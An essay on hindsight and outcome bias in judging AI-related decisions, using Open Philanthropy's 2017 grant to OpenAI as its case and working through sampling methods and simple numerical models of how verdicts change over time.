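Fischhoff writes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that telling people about hindsight bias does little good, and he thinks that changing how they reason about the past may help more. Meuer and colleagues (2022) report that the bias also occurs in written accounts such as Wikipedia articles, so reading about the events doesn't solve the problem either. It is safer to use forecasts that people wrote down before the outcome, such as those in emails or forum posts from 2017.

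Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people judge a decision's quality by its result even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the average rating by 0.70.

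This experiment has held up much better. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, and the effects ranged from 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even the minority who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed an effect of 0.64. On average, participants agreed quite strongly that they should take the outcome into account, so many may have been applying a principle they believed in.

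A bad result is sometimes evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey point out that this is true when we don't know what the decision-maker knew, since people who ignore obvious dangers have more disasters. They told their students the odds, so the result could add no evidence about the decision. With most AI decisions, we know only part of what the decision-maker knew. Many people now call the OpenAI directors' dismissal of Altman a blunder because he soon returned. If his staff had not threatened to leave, the same people might call it brave. His return is some evidence that the directors had not thought enough about the staff, but the directors' messages from before the dismissal would be better evidence. Once we have those, his return should count for very little in judging how well they reasoned.

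### The biggest event and the biggest estimate

People also tend to argue about extreme cases, and they disagree about whether we should expect to overrate or underrate them. Oliver Habryka defended his high estimate of ChatGPT's effect by arguing that the effects of AI products are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest. People may therefore underestimate the largest one. If 99 launches each bring AGI forward by a week and one brings it forward by 20 weeks, that one accounts for 17% of the total, and anyone who assumed that no single launch in a hundred could matter that much would badly underestimate it.

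The opposing argument is about measurement error. Suppose 100 launches have true effects averaging one week, with a standard deviation of one week, and our estimates have a typical error of two weeks. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 6.6 weeks. It will usually belong to a launch with a fairly large effect and a large error in the same direction. Because of this, the best guess for its true effect is only 2.1 weeks, an example of regression to the mean.

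Both arguments can apply to the same launch. Suppose each launch has a 99% chance of being worth one week and a 1% chance of being worth 20, and a careful analyst estimates that one of them was worth 15. What we should believe about that launch depends on how large the analyst's errors usually are.

| Typical error | Best guess for the true effect |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 14 weeks |
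| 8 weeks | Under 2 weeks |

If the errors are small, an ordinary launch would almost never get an estimate of 15 weeks, so this must be the rare launch with a very large effect, and the estimate is too low. If the errors are eight weeks, the highest estimate among 99 ordinary launches would typically be about 21 weeks, so an estimate of 15 weeks is no reason to think this launch is unusual.

Habryka's argument therefore works for things we can measure well. ChatGPT had far more users than any earlier AI product, and no plausible error in counting them would change that. But ChatGPT's effect on the date of AGI is harder to measure. Habryka's and Christiano's guesses differed severalfold, so the errors are probably about as large as the estimates.

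Why we picked the case also matters. If someone estimates the speed-up from 100 launches and reports the largest, the figure is very likely too high, because they have selected for errors that inflate the estimate. We avoid this if we pick ChatGPT for its number of users and only then estimate the speed-up. We should still move a rough estimate partway towards the speed-up we would expect from a product with that many users, which may be much larger than for an ordinary launch.

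### How to draw a fair sample

The basic remedy is to list every decision of a given kind before looking at the outcomes, then investigate a few chosen at random. James Fearon and David Laitin did this for civil wars. According to Jung (2008), they checked their statistical model of which countries have civil wars by writing "random narratives", which combined the model with 25 randomly selected country studies. Fearon and Laitin (2013) argue in *Integrating Qualitative and Quantitative Methods* that a single case study is, almost by definition, a poor way to establish what is generally true across cases.

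A small random sample can miss backfires entirely. If 10% of decisions backfire, a random ten will include none 35% of the time. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) compared rules for choosing cases in computer simulations and found that some were much more reliable than others, which is a reason to think about the rule before starting. A few AI decisions may matter far more than the rest, so a sensible rule is to investigate all the largest decisions and a random selection of the others.

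Open Philanthropy's public list of grants would be a good place to try it. An investigator could take every grant made between 2015 and 2020 that was meant to reduce risks from AI and proceed as follows.

1. Before reading about results, write down what will count as a backfire, such as bringing a dangerous system forward by at least a week compared with no grant. Fix the date of judgment and the number of hours to spend on each grant.
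2. Choose the grants. Suppose there are 120, and the investigator takes the 10 largest and a random 20 of the other 110.
3. Give one group of researchers only the documents from before each award, and ask them how likely a backfire looked. They will recognise the grant to OpenAI, but probably not most of the others.
4. Have a second group trace what each grant did and estimate the probability that it backfired, using the same kinds of records for obscure grants as for famous ones.
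5. Weight the results, so that each of the 20 random grants stands for 5.5 grants.

Suppose the second group finds three backfires among the 10 largest grants and one among the random 20. Simply counting gives 4 out of 30, or 13%. With the weights, the estimate is 3 + 5.5 = 8.5 backfires out of 120, or 7%. One backfire in 20 is compatible with a true rate for the smaller grants of anything from almost zero to 25%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 3% to 25%. That range is wide for 30 investigations, but the famous stories can't narrow it even that far.

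Tracing will rarely give a clear yes or no, so the researchers should add up probabilities. Ten grants that each had a 10% chance of having backfired count as one expected backfire. Recording each as "not proven" and counting none would make the funder look better than it deserved. The researchers should also report the size of each effect, since one grant that lost the world a year would matter more than dozens that each lost it a day.

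The list of grants also leaves out proposals that the funder turned down, some of which might have done good or harm. We can't learn much from grants about founding a laboratory, which happens too rarely for sampling to help.

A separate list should cover the backfires that people predicted. In 2023, for example, safety researchers debated whether publishing work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, would speed up AI. People remember such warnings when they come true and tend to forget the others. Suppose critics had warned about 30 of the 200 decisions and six of those backfired. They would have predicted 30% of the backfires (6 of 20) and warned about 13% of the decisions that didn't backfire (24 of 180). A warning would then raise the probability of a backfire from 10% to 20% (a likelihood ratio of 2.25), which makes it worth taking seriously but doesn't come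 close to settling whether a decision will backfire.

### What one case can still prove

One proven case, however we found it, is enough to refute a general denial, such as the claim that safety research never speeds up dangerous AI. An extreme case can also be the best one for learning how a backfire happens, because people wrote more down and the steps are easier to see.

An unfair sample also doesn't weaken good evidence about an individual case. Suppose an investigator finds a smoking gun with a likelihood ratio of 15, like the manager's email about the OpenAI grant. It raises the probability of a backfire from 10% to about 63% for a decision drawn at random from the 200, and from 57% to 95% for one of the 21 famous stories.

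The higher starting point already accounts for people retelling the story, so the investigator can't count its popularity again as evidence. She should use 57% only if she thinks people really are 12 times as likely to retell a true backfire. If they retell any decision that was followed by a disaster, whether or not the decision caused it, the story's fame isn't evidence about the cause, and she should start from the rate of true backfires among all decisions that preceded a disaster.

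## How the verdict changes with the date of judgment

In July 2023 Ryan Greenblatt thought that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was quite likely the best it had ever made. By that December Wei Dai was describing it as part of a botched attempt to play politics. Both were judging a grant whose three-year term had ended in 2020. A change in verdict over time from net beneficial to net harmful, or the other way round, is called a sign reversal. We need to know why the verdict changed before trusting the later one.

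### What the funder wanted

The partnership was a more important part of the deal than the money. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week, and would argue for more analysis of future policy problems and more research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger deal in response.

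Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large effect. It also hoped to get to know leading researchers and make safety work more respectable. It thought supporting OpenAI was probably good in itself, and did not discuss whether the money might lead to dangerous AI sooner. But it said that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult", so we can't conclude that its staff never considered this.

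The funder also said in advance how it would judge the result, which few funders do. It would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and whether the two organisations agreed about the risks. Renewal after three years would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, or whether the funder's involvement was clearly helping it become one. None of these criteria directly measured whether AI was arriving sooner, so the grant could have met most of them and still have backfired.

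### Verdicts from 2022 to 2026

The in-depth review was due in 2020. Magnuson (2022), in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, reported searching for it and finding nothing. The funder had made no further grants to OpenAI, and he guessed that it had not found OpenAI to be a positive force. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that OpenAI had set up a limited-profit company in 2019 and could raise money elsewhere. The funder would therefore probably have stopped giving regardless of what it thought of the results, so the lack of a renewal is weak evidence of its opinion.

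Greenblatt gave his favourable verdict in the discussion that Remmelt started. He argued that the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and that OpenAI now put more emphasis on alignment. He thought the main danger was that the grant implicitly endorsed OpenAI and so encouraged people worried about AI to work there.

On the same day, 5 July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) over the next four years. In *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, a blogger welcomed the promise as "a real and meaningful commitment" but was deeply sceptical of the research plan. A commenter in Remmelt's discussion, zchuang, thought the promise showed, at least on the face of it, that the grant had been worthwhile.

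Karnofsky was more guarded in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which another commenter posted a few days later. He agreed that faster progress was bad, all else equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had done net harm, and guessed that a company in its place would have cared less about the risks. He also pointed out that the grant was partly a way to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, so it had to be judged separately from OpenAI itself. The sentence in which he compared the grant with the funder's others is garbled in the posted transcript, which makes the transcript a poor source for how highly he rated the grant.

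Then, on 17 November, OpenAI's board removed Altman. Karnofsky had resigned from the board in autumn 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined that September. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, infers from this that Karnofsky chose her to take over his seat. This is plausible but unproven, and people who credit or blame the grant for what happened in November are relying on it.

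The day after the dismissal, one participant in Remmelt's discussion feared that it would prove a disastrous blunder, but allowed some chance that it was one of the best decisions ever made. Another wrote that the grant still seemed a good bet as of 5.36 that afternoon. This participant worried that Altman might start a less careful laboratory, or return to OpenAI and remove the safety-minded directors. Altman did return within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that he later rejoined the board.

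Wei Dai gave his verdict on 2 December in a comment on Salter's *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (2023). He thought the effective altruism movement, to which Open Philanthropy belongs, had given Altman money and credibility in exchange for a board seat without good enough reason to trust him. In his view, the movement then mostly avoided criticising Altman until the directors fired him without warning.

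The compute promise also went badly. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20%. Some of these sources may have had grievances, but Leike's public complaint supports their account. The promise's four-year term ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still keep it through its other safety work.

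Even if OpenAI keeps its promise, the commitment is smaller than it first sounded. Will Aldred, another commenter in Remmelt's discussion, pointed out that it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, and that the computing power used to train AI models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate for four years, it would be about 311 times as large, and the promised fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 0.06% of it.

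OpenAI changed its legal structure in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed its plans for a year. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation much like the "b-corp" the founders had discussed in 2017. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, says a committee of its own board oversees safety across both organisations. This committee also has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, as Сизов reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026).

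Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers at the time of the grant, joined the foundation's board and the safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable, but he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if the company did what the situation required.

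Christiano's appointment to the board should not change anyone's view of the grant unless someone can show that the 2017 partnership affected the choice. He advised the funder, but he was already working at OpenAI in March 2017. His work on RLHF and his later job testing AI models for the American government are enough to explain why the foundation wanted him.

### Three reasons for a changed verdict

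A verdict can change because the decision has had new effects, new facts have come out about its earlier effects, or the judge's standards or forecasts have changed. In this invented example, all three affect one person's view of the grant. The figures are points of benefit relative to making no grant.

| | July 2023 | December 2023 | Why she changed the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on OpenAI so far | +10 | +6 | She learns that Altman told the directors less than she had thought |
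| Influence still to come | +10 | 0 | The directors lose their seats |
| Harm from speeding up AI | −8 | −16 | She now thinks that each lost month matters twice as much |
| Total | +12 | −10 | |

The total falls by 22 points, but only 4 of those correct her beliefs about what had already happened. Another 10 come from the loss of the seats, which nobody could have counted in July, though she could have allowed for the possibility. The remaining 8 come from a change in her values. If she reported only that she had "changed her mind about the grant", nobody could tell how much of the change was due to evidence.

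Some real evidence belongs in the first row. After removing Altman, the four directors signed a memo saying that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. A commenter quotes it from the *New York Times* in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. The directors were defending themselves, but Shivon Zilis's testimony about the launch of ChatGPT also supports their claim. If they were right, the seat was already worth less in July 2023 than Greenblatt supposed.

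New facts could also improve the verdict. One forum user recalls an Open Philanthropy staff member saying that the board seat had led to good changes at OpenAI that she could not describe for legal reasons. This is second-hand and comes from the funder's side, so it deserves little weight for now. But if the board's records ever confirm it, the grant will look better even though its effects will not have changed.

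zchuang's verdict in July 2023 rested on a forecast, because no computing power had yet gone to the new team. When the promise fell through, the grant had not done any additional harm, and zchuang only had to withdraw credit given too early. It is also far from clear that the grant deserved the credit in the first place. OpenAI made the promise more than six years after the grant and nearly two years after Karnofsky left the board, and its own researchers had reasons to want the team.

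The standards for judging a decision can change even when no new facts emerge. Nick Laing disagreed with Greenblatt about how to weigh a speed-up against more attention to safety, but added that a decent counterargument could reverse his view.

We can find out why a verdict changed by imagining a judge on the earlier date who knew everything that had happened by then and shared the later judge's values. If she would have reached the later verdict, the earlier judge was missing facts or had different values. If she would have reached the earlier verdict, events since then changed it.

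### A model of delayed reversal

Some decisions do most of their harm early and most of their good late. Suppose a decision does 4 units of harm a year for three years. Its benefits start at 1 unit and rise by 1 each year.

| Year | Cost | Benefit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | −6 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | +3 |

The net total is most negative at the end of year three, when the costs have just stopped and the yearly benefit is the highest it has been. It turns positive in year five. Someone who reviews the decision at the end of year three, as a funder might when a three-year grant ends, will therefore see it at its worst.

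The verdict flips sooner if the benefits grow faster. If they start at 1 and rise by g each year, they add up to n + g × n(n − 1)/2 after n years, and the decision is beneficial so far once this sum exceeds the total cost of 12.

| Yearly rise in benefits | First year with a positive total |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 7 |
| 0 | 13 |
| −0.25 | Never; the total settles at −9.5 |

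An interruption can also keep the verdict from flipping. If the benefits rise by 1 a year but stop for good after year four, the total stays at −2. Someone who thinks the board seat was becoming more valuable until November 2023 might see the grant this way.

A late harm can reverse a verdict that has already changed once. With the original figures, the total reaches +16 in year seven. If a dangerous AI system then arrives early and does 30 units of damage in year eight, the total falls to −6. It returns to +3 in year nine if the benefits keep growing. So four judges assessing the decision in years three, seven, eight and nine could alternately condemn and approve it without any of them making a mistake.

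Someone who knew the figures in advance would have expected these reversals. She could have said on the first day that the decision would be worth +3 after five years, and would never have had to change that verdict.

In practice people have to guess whether the benefits will continue. Suppose that at the end of year three they will either keep rising by 1 a year or stop at once. With a five-year horizon, the final total will be +3 if they continue and −6 if they stop, so the decision is worth defending only if the chance that they continue is above two-thirds. With a ten-year horizon, the totals will be +43 and −6, and a chance of just over 12% is enough. Two people can agree about everything that has happened and about the chance of future benefits, and still give opposite verdicts because one is looking further ahead. The longer horizon isn't automatically better, because it gives more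 weight to the years that are hardest to predict.

### ChatGPT and earlier attention from governments

The release of ChatGPT also looks better or worse depending on the date of judgment. In early 2023, its clearest effect was that Google and other companies rushed to compete. Then governments began to respond. Altman testified before a US Senate committee in May 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models. At the end of that year, someone could reasonably have thought that the benefits of the early alarm were growing and would soon outweigh the harms.

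They grew less than that person would have hoped. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Some of the benefit remained, because the American institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Christiano worked there on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

A fair verdict counts only the difference that ChatGPT's release made. GPT-4 would probably have alarmed governments anyway in March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT came out. Karnofsky suggested that regulation may depend more on the calendar than research does, because officials start work when something alarms them.

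Suppose he is right, and governments began their work the full 3.5 months sooner, but only 30% of the speed-up carried over to dangerous AI systems. Those systems would arrive about one month sooner. Governments would have about 2.5 more months to prepare for them, while safety researchers already at work would lose a month. If all of the speed-up carried over, governments would gain no time and the researchers would lose 3.5 months. Whether the decision is judged harmful or beneficial therefore depends partly on what governments do with any extra time, which an election can change.

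Karnofsky viewed founding a careful AI laboratory less negatively in 2023 than in mid-2022, because he worried less about acceleration once ChatGPT was out. He later said the downsides had kept shrinking, though he was still ambivalent.

His 2023 view reflected a changed forecast and concerned what somebody should do next. It doesn't improve the verdict on Anthropic's founding in 2021, when the company had far fewer rivals, though it is easy to misapply because both judgments concern the same laboratory.

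### If every verdict can flip

Giving a verdict may seem pointless if later events can always reverse it. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman described an extreme case, in which a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. For about two thousand years, anyone counting only the effects so far might have judged his mercy harmless or good. No one can wait for all of a decision's effects before judging it.

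But a verdict that may change later can still be definite if the judge states its date, how far ahead they looked and what would reverse it. For the OpenAI grant, the verdict might look like this.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the contrast? | Open Philanthropy gives OpenAI nothing in 2017 and gets no board seat |
| What is the date of judgment? | October 2026 |
| What is the horizon? | Effects on OpenAI's speed and conduct up to the end of 2026 |
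| What is the verdict? | Unproven either way; most of the influence that the grant bought was probably gone by the end of 2023 |
| What would make it clearly favourable? | Board records showing that Karnofsky changed or stopped a dangerous project |
| What would make it clearly unfavourable? | Budgets from 2017 showing that nobody else would have paid for work that led to the GPT models |
| What should not change it? | New safety promises, or appointments with no link to the grant |

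The judge should fill in the last three rows before any such evidence appears. Otherwise a supporter can credit the grant with any good news and blame others for the bad.

Whether the funder made a good decision in 2017 is a different question. New evidence about what its staff knew then can change the answer, but later effects can't. Fowler, in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, argued after Altman's return that the grant had been so obviously bad that its backers should have no part in decisions about AI safety. One of his reasons was that the board had been unable to remove Altman. Another contributor replied that when the directors fired Altman, betting markets had put a substantial chance on his staying out, and that if he had, Fowler would not have called the grant's influence underwhelming. Fowler answered that Open Philanthropy knew more than the bettors did. But what it knew in November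 2023 has little bearing on whether it chose well in 2017. A third contributor separated the two questions, judging that the grant had probably done harm but was "great" given what people could have known beforehand.

When a long shot fails, that is only weak evidence that it was a foolish bet. Suppose a sensible bet of this kind succeeds 10% of the time and a foolish one 1% of the time. The sensible bet then fails 90% of the time and the foolish one 99%. Someone who began with even odds that the grant was sensible should be 48% confident of that after learning that it failed, compared with 91% if it had succeeded.

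Criticism from the time is better evidence, because the critic could not have known the result. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, noted that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI mainly gained Open Philanthropy's public backing. Six years later, Greenblatt named the same endorsement as the main possible harm. Because Hoffman had already pointed to the endorsement in 2017, Open Philanthropy could have foreseen this harm.

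The funder's sources of advice also bear on the quality of the decision. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing this, but some of its advisers still had an interest in thinking well of OpenAI. That conflict of interest would count against the decision even if everything had gone well afterwards. Nobody in 2017 could have been expected to foresee that Amodei's sister would help to found a rival and that Karnofsky would give up his seat as a result.

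Later choices should be judged separately from the decision to buy the seat. One contributor to Fowler's discussion thought that losing the seat had destroyed the value of the deal, and was surprised that its holders had not tried harder to keep it. Wei Dai thought that if the point was to gain influence from the inside, they had "played terribly". Both could be right even if buying the seat was sensible. But the funder should have allowed for the chance that the seat would be used badly when it decided how much the seat was worth. For example, if a well-used seat was worth 10 units, a badly used one did 5 units of harm, and the chance of using it well was 60%, its expected value was 4 units, not 10. If that chance was below one in three, the expected value would have been negative even if the seat had been free.
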